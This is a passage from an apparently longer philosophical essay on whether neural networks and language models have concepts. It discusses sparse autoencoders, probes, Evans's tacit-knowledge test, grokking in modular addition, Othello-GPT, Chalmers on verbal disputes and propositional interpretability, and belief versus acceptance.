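Retraining an autoencoder can also change the features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting values. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of the model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred from one seed to another. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model really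 uses.

The features that recur seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial example, dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the same small region of the activation space but divided it along different axes. An unstable feature may therefore be an arbitrary part of a real structure in the activations.

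Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain the right units. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. They used a small model, GPT-2, and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had.

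Leask and colleagues tested whether features were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that the first had found. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They use coloured shapes to illustrate why a feature can have parts. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square by activating two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the larger dictionary even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

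Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. So whether a model has an "Einstein" feature can depend on how large a dictionary the researchers trained. The model works the same way whichever dictionary they use, so there may still be a fact about whether it has the concept EINSTEIN, but nobody can settle the question by looking up "Einstein" in a single dictionary.

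### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that language models represent many properties as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that everything a network represents is a direction or a sum of directions, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and one could find out whether the network had the concept PRIME NUMBER by checking the list for "prime".

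One reason for doubt is that some steps in a calculation have no such meaning. For example, a program that repeats an operation seven times may count the repetitions as it goes. The count is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so examples of texts on which it was high would not reveal its purpose.

Dennett gave another reason, long before these methods existed, when he argued that a system can represent something *tacitly*. A chess player may picture the board explicitly but have no explicit representation of how knights move, because her skills work together so that she moves them correctly. Not every rule can be explicit, since the player would then need further rules for applying each rule, and so on without end. A network might likewise test 91 for divisors by a routine that contains no "prime" direction, and so have the inferential competence without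 the feature.

Sums of directions also have trouble with order. Zhang and McCoy point out that a plain sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same as the sum for 7, 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, it could not distinguish the thought that 7 is prime and 12 is even from the thought that 12 is prime and 7 is even. They propose that networks combine each item with a role before adding. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

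f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃

where each f is the vector for a number, each r is the vector for a position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In small networks that copied or reversed sequences, they replaced the real activations with ones built from this formula, and the output was correct 99.97% of the time. For language models reading simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations.

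This kind of structure is closer to what Evans's generality constraint requires, because any item can in principle fill any role. Zhang and McCoy also derive linear probes and sparse autoencoders from it. These methods might therefore work well even if a list of separate features is not the best description of the network. But Zhang and McCoy chose sequences and sentences with a fixed form, so it is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary text.

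### The methods in 2026

Researchers still use both methods, with more checks than in 2019 or 2024. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states will lead to success when researchers transfer them to another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting a state's position. The paper includes a control that shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, which shows that they detect something besides position.

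Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features recur when it is retrained with a new seed. They advise researchers to publish this figure, try several designs and present the features as one approximate way of dividing up the activations. They suggest that probes and other methods that use labelled examples may be more reliable when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. On their advice, a researcher interested in PRIME NUMBER would start with a probe and use sparse autoencoders mainly to discover unanticipated features.

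Researchers also ask three questions about any feature claimed to be meaningful: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour that goes with the concept, and whether it affects that concept without affecting others. Activating the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge, which is evidence for a yes to the second question. To answer the first, one would remove the feature and ask the model which famous red bridge crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay. If the model still answered correctly, it must have had another way to reach the answer.

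## 1981 to 2026: whether inner mechanisms settle the question

Intervening on a thinker's inner mechanisms can show whether her inferences have a common source, which her test scores can't show. A pupil might draw eight inferences about primes because she has learnt eight unrelated facts, or because all eight depend on one thing she has learnt. If having the concept PRIME NUMBER consists in having such a common source, a close enough examination of her inner mechanisms would settle whether she has it. Gareth Evans devised a test of this kind in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), and Martin Davies later applied it to neural networks.

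### A hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names, a to j, to one of ten predicates, F to O. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald. Two speakers might understand all 100 sentences equally well. One has learnt each sentence separately and has 100 separate dispositions. The other has 20 states, one for each name and predicate, and combines them.

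An injury might reveal the difference between the speakers, though their conversation would not. If the first speaker loses one disposition, she stops understanding one sentence. If the second loses her state for "a", she stops understanding all ten sentences about John. If she also loses her state for "F", the total rises to 19, because the two groups of ten overlap in "Fa". The second speaker would also learn a new name differently. Once someone tells her whom it stands for, she understands ten new sentences, while the first speaker has to learn each one separately.

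Such a pattern is strong evidence, because if the first speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate would be about 1 in 866 billion. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* that, on Evans's approach, whether a theory of what a speaker understands is correct depends on the causal structure of her physical states. Two theories can therefore agree about the meaning of every sentence while only one is true of her.

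Evans was writing about how people understand a language, so applying his test to concepts takes a further step. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* takes a step of this kind, arguing from our ordinary picture of thoughts, concepts and inference that thinking uses sentence-like structures in the head. It then finds a tension between that ordinary picture and neural network models of the mind, and discusses whether we might have to give the picture up. The risk in tying concepts so closely to inner structure is that neuroscientists could discover that nobody has any concepts. Most people would probably respond by dropping the structural requirement rather than denying that people have concepts.

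### One fact, many wordings

In 1990 Davies set three conditions for saying that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule, meaning that the rule describes something inside the network that guides its behaviour, although the network does not contain a statement of the rule:

- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs mean something.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, a common mechanism produces them.
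- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that need the same treatment share a physical property that sets the mechanism going.

Davies thought that typical neural networks failed the third condition. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single property. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, replies that similar activations are enough. A language model gives related inputs nearby vectors, so the same later parts of the model can process them.

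As evidence, Budding cites a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited single facts in a language model's weights, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After an edit, the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original prompt too, and its answers about unrelated facts usually stayed the same. If the model had stored a separate answer for each wording, only its answer to the edited wording should have changed.

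The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and some disturbed other facts. Another group later found that editing the model elsewhere worked about as well as editing it where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found the state the model normally uses. The model does seem to use something in common to answer the paraphrases, wherever it is. But the paraphrases are all ways of asking where the tower is, and a concept has to support inferences that differ from one another much more than these paraphrases do.

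### Ablating the pupil's inferences

Suppose a network draws the same eight of the ten inferences about primes as the pupil does in writing. Researchers look for a state that is active when the network treats a number as prime, remove it, and ask the ten questions again. Here are three invented results:

| Network | Inferences drawn before | Inferences drawn after | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
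| C | 8 | 7 | separate mechanisms |
| D | 8 | 0 | one shared state |
| E | 8 | 4 | two states, each behind half of the inferences |

The researchers would need a control, since Network D might have lost the ability to read numbers. If it still answers questions about even numbers and squares, the damage is specific to primes. They could also switch the state on for 9. Network D should then answer both that 9 has exactly two divisors and that nobody can arrange nine chairs in two or more equal rows with more than one chair in each. In Network C, one of these answers could change without the other.

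The same method could help explain the mistakes. If the state is active for 1 and the network then treats 1 like any other prime, the state itself is faulty. If the state is inactive for 1, the error comes from somewhere else and may be only a slip.

Most usefully, the researchers could investigate why the network does better in one setting than in another. Suppose it scores 8 on questions in one format and 5 on questions in a second. If removing a single state reduces both scores to 0, the network uses one competence for both formats, and something in the second format interferes with it. If the first score falls to 0 and the second stays at 5, the network has two competences. Examining the mechanism would therefore answer a question about partial competence that behavioural scores, such as those of the market children in Kolkata, could not settle.

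### A network that learns to add

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have traced the growth of a mechanism most completely in small networks that learn arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

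The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Adding 71 to 55 means turning 55 steps and then another 71, which goes once round and ends at 13. The network does this on five circles at once and gives each possible answer c a score. Leaving out the different weights it gives the circles, the score is

score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113, so every term is 1:

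| Candidate answer | Term for k = 14 | Term for k = 35 | Total of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 1.40 |

The first circle alone can hardly tell 13 from 21, but the second rules 21 out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's activations. Ten directions in the activations carry the sines and cosines for the five circles. When they kept only those directions, the network's loss, which measures its error, fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability. So thousands of sums depend on the same few states, much as the ten sentences about John depend on the state for "a".

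The network did not start out like this. Nanda and colleagues divide its training into three phases, measured in passes through the training sums:

| Passes | Inside the network | Answers to new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorises the training sums | poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | the general circuit grows | still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | the memorised answers disappear | suddenly become almost perfect |

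They went back to earlier stages of training to follow the circuit's growth. They kept only the five circles to measure how well the network could do with the general method alone, then removed them to measure how much of its success on the training sums still came from memory. Both measures changed gradually, well before the answers to new sums improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the delay by treating the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general method until that method is strong enough to compete.

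### When the network came to have the concept

Crediting the finished network with the concept ADDITION MODULO 113 is generous, because it can only produce the answer to a sum, and Evans's generality constraint requires much more. If it does have the concept, the test results suggest that it acquired it rather suddenly, after about 10,000 passes. The mechanism suggests an earlier date, because by 9,400 passes the circuit was largely in place and the memorised answers were hiding it. Researchers can name this obstacle, remove it and see the performance improve, which is what it takes to defend a claim of hidden competence.

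Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, however, examining the mechanism dates the concept no better than examining behaviour does. The circuit strengthens gradually, like the child's understanding of doctors, and there is no step at which it starts being a circuit for addition. Measuring its growth doesn't supply a boundary either. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Here the measure records how well the network does with the five circles it ended up using. A network that used five other circles would score badly on this measure but still add perfectly.

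Some networks never fully change from memorising to using a general method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats training as a competition between memorising circuits and general ones. Training penalises large weights, so it favours whichever kind gets the right answers with smaller weights. The paper reports that this account correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that had learnt the general method goes back to memorising when researchers continue its training on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", a network ends up with a middling score on new sums. We know why a semi-grokked network stays only partly competent, but that doesn't settle whether it has the concept.

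### Three routes to 95

Large language models also seem to add without following the method children learn at school. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on research at Anthropic to describe how Claude 3.5 computes 36 + 59. One route estimates the sum at about 92, another gives its last digit as 5, and a third gives its last two digits as 95. The routes run in parallel and together favour 95, which is also the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

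When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got the answer, it gave the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had presumably learnt that explanation from texts that teach arithmetic. It appears to use at least partly separate states to calculate a sum and to explain one, though each set of states may serve thousands of different sums.

Evans distinguished beliefs, which can serve many purposes, from states of tacit knowledge, which serve only one, such as helping a speaker understand sentences. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, warn a friend or poison an enemy. Budding adds that people can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts they would need to state it. Claude's routes to 95 may be tacit in the same way. If so, they don't show by themselves that Claude has the concept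 ADDITION, no matter how many sums Claude uses them for. It would matter more whether Claude also uses the same states when it explains a sum, checks someone else's or decides that a problem calls for addition.

But a mismatch between the method someone uses and the one they describe is weak evidence that they lack a concept. An adult might work out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 and then describe column addition to a child who asks how adding works, and nobody would conclude from this that she lacks the concept ADDITION.

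### A board that matters less towards the end

Othello-GPT is a small language model that researchers trained only on the moves of games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but it learnt to produce legal moves, even in lines of play they had left out of its training.

Beckmann and Queloz recount how two groups looked for a representation of the board in the model's activations. Linear probes failed to identify which squares were black and which white, but succeeded almost perfectly when the second group used them to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Changing the represented position led the model to produce moves that were legal only on the altered board. Many different moves therefore depend on one shared representation, as Evans's test requires.

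In the last moves of a game, the model seems to rely less on this representation. The researchers suggested that when few squares are left, simpler rules of thumb find a legal move with less computation. A test that counted only legal moves could miss this change. In Kolkata, by contrast, the children's scores differed and the cause was unknown.

A chess player who recites a memorised opening and only later starts to think does not acquire the concept CHECKMATE on the tenth move. She already has it if she could use it when a position called for it. Similarly, Othello-GPT need not lose its concept of the board between the middle of the game and the end, even if it stops using it. Researchers could test whether it still has the concept by giving it late positions in which the rules of thumb fail.

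### A motley mix

Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures are typical of language models. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model develops, so it ends up with a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general circuits. These run side by side, and the output combines their effects. As evidence, they cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who looked for weights that matter only for a few inputs. Removing those weights made a model worse at reciting texts and at answering questions from memory, but had little effect on its logical reasoning.

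A model can therefore contain a good circuit whose output other mechanisms override. Beckmann and Queloz describe a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments, while other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are. The model more readily accepts the argument that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits, than the argument that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The two arguments differ slightly in form, since the second is valid only if there are apples, but this probably does not explain the model's preference.

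They conclude that even wide success leaves open whether a model relies on a few general principles or on many shortcuts. By contrast, they say, people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. This may overrate people, since most fail the abstract version of Wason's card problem, and nobody has traced human reasoning in as much detail as is possible for a small network.

It is hard to give a yes-or-no answer when only one of a model's mechanisms, a general circuit, looks like possession of the concept. If having that circuit is enough, the model has the concept even when shortcuts usually determine its answers. If the circuit also has to control the output, we need to say how often it must do so. A model whose general circuit determined 60% of its answers would be as hard to classify as the pupil.

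### How much sharing is enough

Evans compared two extremes, but there are speakers in between. A speaker of his language might have two states for each name, one that she uses with the predicates F to J and one that she uses with K to O. If she lost one of her two states for John's name, she would lose five sentences about him and keep the other five. Another speaker might have five states for each name. The series ends with the speaker who has 100 separate dispositions, and there is no obvious point along it at which speakers stop having a single way of thinking about John.

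The extreme cases are still clear, as they were with Mrs T. The network had no general method when it had only memorised its training sums, but it had one by the end of training. Degrees of sharing also have an advantage over scores on ten questions, because they explain why a thinker's answers tend to be right or wrong together. If possession comes in degrees, the degree of sharing is a better candidate for what they measure than firing strength or a test score.

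But how widely a state is shared still depends on which inferences are counted. Suppose that one state underlies six of the eight inferences a network draws about primes, or 75%. If researchers add twelve more inferences and the state underlies only three of them, the share falls to 9 out of 20, or 45%, even though the network has not changed. A 60% threshold would be a pass mark, and the theories of vagueness apply to it as they did to the teacher's.

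### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, report a finding by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This threatens Evans's test. If one description of a network contains a single shared "prime" state and an equally good description contains three separate states, the test gives two different results.

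Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real mechanism. Similarly, the best way to divide up a network may depend on what researchers want to explain or control. On this view, getting different features after retraining a sparse autoencoder need not be a defect.

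Descriptions at different levels can still agree about what depends on what. A doctor and a chemist describe the same poisoning in different terms and predict the same death. If every good description of a network implies that one intervention removes all eight inferences, the other differences between the descriptions do not matter to the test. The problem arises when descriptions conflict about whether the inferences share a source and no feasible intervention can decide between them. There may then be no fact about whether the inferences have a common source, and those who identify possession of the concept with a common source would have to say that there is no fact about possession either.

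Two networks can also behave alike but work differently. Sun and Toneva studied the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods, four that sort the list and check the result and two that detect duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each method, all at least 96% accurate. Their measure compares the internal representations of two networks, and a value near 1 means the representations give no reason to think the methods differ. Pairs of networks that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs made up of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

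Researchers can sometimes distinguish methods that produce the same behaviour, and Sun and Toneva suggest that similarity of method may come in degrees. But a different method need not mean a different concept. One pupil might test whether 91 is prime by dividing it by small primes, and another by crossing out multiples on a grid, yet both can have the concept PRIME NUMBER. A theory of concepts therefore has to say which differences in mechanism amount to a difference in concept.

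### What the finding is evidence of

Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, such as a direction in a network's activations, from its *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. Ablating a vehicle shows what it does, but determining whether it represents primes, odd numbers that look hard to divide, or only the word "prime" requires a theory of content.

A network might have a single state that underlies eight of the ten inferences, yet count 1 as prime. Someone who follows Peacocke's approach and treats the full definition as central would say that the network lacks the concept PRIME NUMBER. Fodor would ask whether the state has the right lawful connection to primes. Bealer would ask what would seem true to the network in better conditions, if anything seems true to it at all. All three could agree about every measurement of the network and still disagree about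 whether it has the concept.

The obvious reply is to turn the test into a theory, on which having a concept is having a state that many inferences share. The case of a perfect memoriser gives this some support. Someone who had learnt all 12,769 sums modulo 113 by heart could answer every one correctly, yet might have no idea how any two of the answers are connected. We would naturally say that she doesn't yet understand what she is doing, so some sharing seems necessary for understanding.

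It does not make sharing sufficient for possession, because tacit states can be shared too, and it does not show that sharing is necessary. The memoriser could still wonder why the numbers start again after 112, and she would then apparently be thinking about addition modulo 113. Someone who already accepts that a person can have a concept without understanding it will say that the test measures understanding.

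### What lies outside the weights

If Burge is right that other speakers partly determine which concept someone has, the weights cannot contain the whole answer. Every ablation would have the same effect on two copies of one network, even if only one of them was in use in a community that counts 1 as a prime and so was right to call it prime. (This assumes that networks can rely on a community at all.)

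A defender of inner mechanisms can concede that they don't settle which concept a network has, but maintain that they settle whether its inferences belong together. Either both copies have a shared state or neither does. Researchers could even study part of deference by examining these mechanisms. They could tell the model during a conversation that 1 is not prime, then check whether the correction reaches every inference through the shared state or only changes the next answer. This would show how the model uses a correction, but not that its word "prime" means what mathematicians mean by it.

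### Quus in a finite network

A description of the mechanism seems to offer what Kripke's sceptic asked for, a fact about the thinker that goes beyond her past answers. Budding notes that the same behaviour can fit several sets of rules and argues that interventions can distinguish the underlying structures. The modular addition network is a particularly favourable case because it has only 12,769 possible inputs and researchers can check every one, whereas a person who adds will always leave some numbers untried.

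Even so, we could not tell from the checked answers or the circuit which of the network's symbols stands for the number 1. If we multiply every number by 3, starting again from 0 after 112, the sum 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 52 + 100 = 39, which is also correct, as is every other sum converted this way. There are 112 such relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing. Researchers know which symbol is 1 because they assigned the symbols. Field's community of mathematicians had the same problem telling apart the two square roots of −1.

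The sceptic's question about mistakes also applies to the network. Halfway through training, it answered new sums wrongly because memorised material interfered with the growing circuit. We can call those answers errors only if we treat the circuit as what the network was really doing and the memorised material as noise. The sceptic will ask why both are not equally part of the function the network computed at the time.

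One answer, which Beckmann and Queloz mention, is that training gives a network's internal states a function, much as natural selection gives one to the heart, so that a state can fail to do what it is for. But the network was trained on only 30% of the sums, and these fit addition no better than they fit a function that agrees with addition on those sums and gives 5 everywhere else. The penalty on large weights helps to explain why the network ended up adding, since the general method needs less weight than a long list of memorised answers. The sceptic can accept this account of how the circuit arose and still ask why the half-trained network's answers ought to have matched the simpler function.

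## 2011 to 2026: proposals to set the yes-or-no question aside

If philosophers can agree about every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has the concept PRIME NUMBER, perhaps researchers should stop asking. They can bypass the question by asking others that have answers: which numbers the network treats as prime, what it infers from that, and which inferences fail when someone removes an internal state. They can do this without denying that there is a fact about whether the network has the concept, since there may be such a fact even if nothing else depends on it.

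### Banning the word "possess"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for whether a disagreement is only about words. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The man passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once people distinguish these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

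The test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, unless the language has simply run out of words for the issue.

The exception in the last step covers a few basic notions. Chalmers thinks two people could agree about everything else and still have a real disagreement about whether an act is right or whether mice are conscious. He calls such disputes "bedrock".

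Suppose a follower of Burge says that a pupil who counts 1 as prime possesses the concept PRIME NUMBER, and a follower of the early Peacocke says that she does not. Following Chalmers, we can ban the word "possess" and introduce two new terms. She possesses₁ a concept if she knows a little about it and defers to other speakers about the rest. She possesses₂ it if she finds its defining inferences compelling. Both sides can agree that she possesses₁ PRIME NUMBER but does not possess₂ it, and they can agree about what she will say when her teacher corrects her.

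They may still disagree about whether her thought "1 is prime" is false. According to Burge it is, but if she is thinking with the concept PRIME NUMBER OR 1, it is true. If we ban "thinks" as well, both sides could again agree that she is wrong by her community's standard and right by the rule that best fits her answers. Anyone who believes that a question remains has to explain what depends on its answer.

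Chalmers includes "What is a concept?" and "What is meaning?" among the questions that tend to produce verbal disputes. He expects there to be several kinds of content, each useful for explaining different things. Fodor, however, thought psychology needs laws about everyone who shares a given belief. If only one kind of content could appear in such laws, which kind it is would be a real question. The test can therefore give different results for different pairs of philosophers, as Chalmers emphasises.

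A verbal dispute can also have a correct answer. Chalmers imagines two people who agree about a man's height but disagree about whether he is tall. If epistemicists are right about vague words, one of the two people is correct. The dispute is still verbal, because settling it would reveal nothing more about the man. Likewise, learning the correct threshold for "has the concept" would reveal nothing more about the person whose concept is in question.

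Chalmers thinks it would be "fetishistic" to place a high value on a true belief about concept possession for its own sake once we know everything else. But he allows that words matter when a law or a contract depends on them, or when they carry moral weight, as "torture" does. He also thinks that mathematicians made substantive progress when they analysed the concept of a limit, because they found a property that could be used to define derivatives and continuous functions. A theory of possession could be valuable for the same reason if it identified one kind of state that explained most of what people want possession to explain.

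### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz want to get beyond the yes-or-no question of whether language models understand. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers according to what a model connects:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to form facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can be static, with the facts stored in the weights, or dynamic, like Othello-GPT's record of a changing board.
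- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one procedure, as in the network that learnt to add modulo 113.

A mechanism can be very general without reaching the third tier. An *induction head* is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. After one mention of "Harry Potter", it can complete the next "Harry" with "Potter". It does this for any sequence, even random words, but it doesn't connect facts.

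Because a model is a varied mix of mechanisms, Beckmann and Queloz ask which of them handle a given task, and at which tier. For example, when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely. A second route responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. A single yes-or-no answer about whether the model understands the sentence would leave out the different contributions of these routes.

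The border between the first two tiers is less clear than it looks. Beckmann and Queloz put the link from "cat" to "mammal" in the first tier because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a cat, and the link from the bridge to San Francisco in the second because that link is contingent. But on their account the same layers of the network retrieve both kinds of link in much the same way, so inspecting the mechanism will not show which kind a link is. They set aside the long-running dispute over whether anyone can draw this line sharply.

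PRIME NUMBER is hard to fit into the tiers, since no truth about primes is contingent and "7 is prime" has no obvious place in the second tier. Anyone who sorts a model's links into tiers has to decide which ones belong to the concept, and localists and holists disagree about that. The decision matters less here than in a theory of possession, where picking the wrong links leads to the wrong verdict, because a link in the wrong tier is still part of the description.

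### Two models that both score 8

Suppose that two models, X and Y, each draw the same 8 of the 10 inferences about primes. Model X draws them all through one shared feature. Model Y has a separate shortcut for each. Researchers test both on 100 primes that neither model has met before and obtain these invented results:

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: new primes on which each state works | 90% | 90% |
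| Causal role: what happens when researchers remove a state | the inferences that use it fail | the inference that uses it fails |
| Sharing: how many of the eight inferences use the same state | 8 | 1 |

Both models draw an average of 7.2 of the eight inferences about a new prime. But Model X draws all eight for 90 of the 100 primes and none for the other 10. If Model Y's shortcuts fail independently, it draws all eight for only about 43 primes, since 0.9⁸ is about 0.43, and it almost never misses all eight.

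This difference would matter to someone using the models. A mistake by Model X about 907 is reason to distrust everything else it infers about 907, but a mistake by Model Y is no reason to doubt its other seven inferences. In a proof that needs four of the inferences about one new prime, Model X would succeed 90% of the time and Model Y about 66%. Correcting the feature's response to 907 would repair all of Model X's inferences about that number, while Model Y might need eight separate repairs.

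The profile also suggests how each model would learn a further fact, that every prime p divides 2ᵖ − 2. Model X could connect this fact to the feature it already has, so a few examples might be enough for it to apply the rule to most primes. Model Y has no shared state to connect the fact to.

These predictions depend on all three measures. If the feature covered only 30% of new primes, Model X would fail on most of them. If removing the feature changed nothing, we could learn little about the model's answers from the feature's coverage.

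Neither a verdict of "yes" for both models nor a score of 0.8 for both predicts any of these differences. A single figure such as Rule and Piantadosi's T(c) − R(c) could also be the same for both. Defining possession by shared states does separate them, because Model X then has the concept and Model Y lacks it. But that verdict only repeats one line of the profile, and it leaves out the 10% of primes on which Model X fails completely.

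### Logging a system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that a list of active features is not enough to understand an AI system. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either. A system that assesses loans might represent members of some group being refused loans because it believes this often happens, or because it has this as a goal.

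Chalmers therefore recommends *propositional interpretability*, which explains a system by the beliefs, desires, degrees of confidence and other attitudes it has toward whole propositions. The central challenge is *thought logging*, building a tool that records a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Some attitudes are active at a given moment and would show up in a neural network's activations. Others, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, are inactive, and the network's weights would encode them.

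This brings back the question about concepts, because on one standard view, which Chalmers sets out first, propositions are composed of concepts. The entry "believes that 7 is prime" then attributes to the system a thought containing PRIME NUMBER. If the system also treats 1 as a prime, perhaps the entry should contain PRIME NUMBER OR 1 instead.

The choice makes little difference when the system is thinking about 7, but it could have serious consequences in other cases. Suppose a system manages people's savings, and its log lists not harming its clients as a goal. If the state behind that entry responds only to physical injury, a supervisor who reads "harming" in the ordinary sense will wrongly expect the system to avoid ruining clients financially.

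Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. On this view, a log can record beliefs without listing concepts. But truths of arithmetic are true in every possible world, so the log would have the same entry for the belief that 7 is prime and the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

Chalmers himself loosens the requirements by allowing *generalized* propositional attitudes. A thermostat can then have the goal that the room is at 70 degrees, although it has no mind, and a mouse's map of its surroundings can count as a representation, although no sentence expresses it. This avoids the controversy over whether AI systems have minds. The log could also contain an invented label for whatever the savings system is trying to avoid, and the supervisor would then need to find out which cases the label covers.

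Researchers who name a single feature have the same problem. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe trained on texts about politicians may instead detect politics, or people in general, unless researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, similarly worry that probes for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe.

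### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that methods that examine a model's internal states are too fragile to show by themselves that the model has beliefs. Researchers usually begin with a list of what beliefs do and look for an internal state that does those things. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, for example, propose that a state counts as a belief if it is generally accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, works across different subjects and guides the system's output.

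Researchers have had difficulty even with the first item. One early probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tried it on statements containing "not". Later work on larger models found a direction in the activations that worked better. Another study found two directions, one general and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

The main objection concerns *acceptance*, a state that Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. An engineer may believe that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes but, to set a safe limit, accept that it can carry only 30, and then plan and draw conclusions from the lower figure. Belief follows the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at risk, so one can find out which figure she believes by changing the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too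 coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. They also doubt that probes could reveal a fragmented thinker of the kind Elga and Rayo describe, whose available information changes with the task.

Friedman and Duede recommend combining internal methods with demanding tests of a model's behaviour in many settings. Their argument is convincing against inferring a belief from a probe's success on one collection of sentences. It is less convincing as a reason to put behaviour first, because researchers can also vary the stakes while they read or change a model's activations. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself, but so would designing the behavioural tests.

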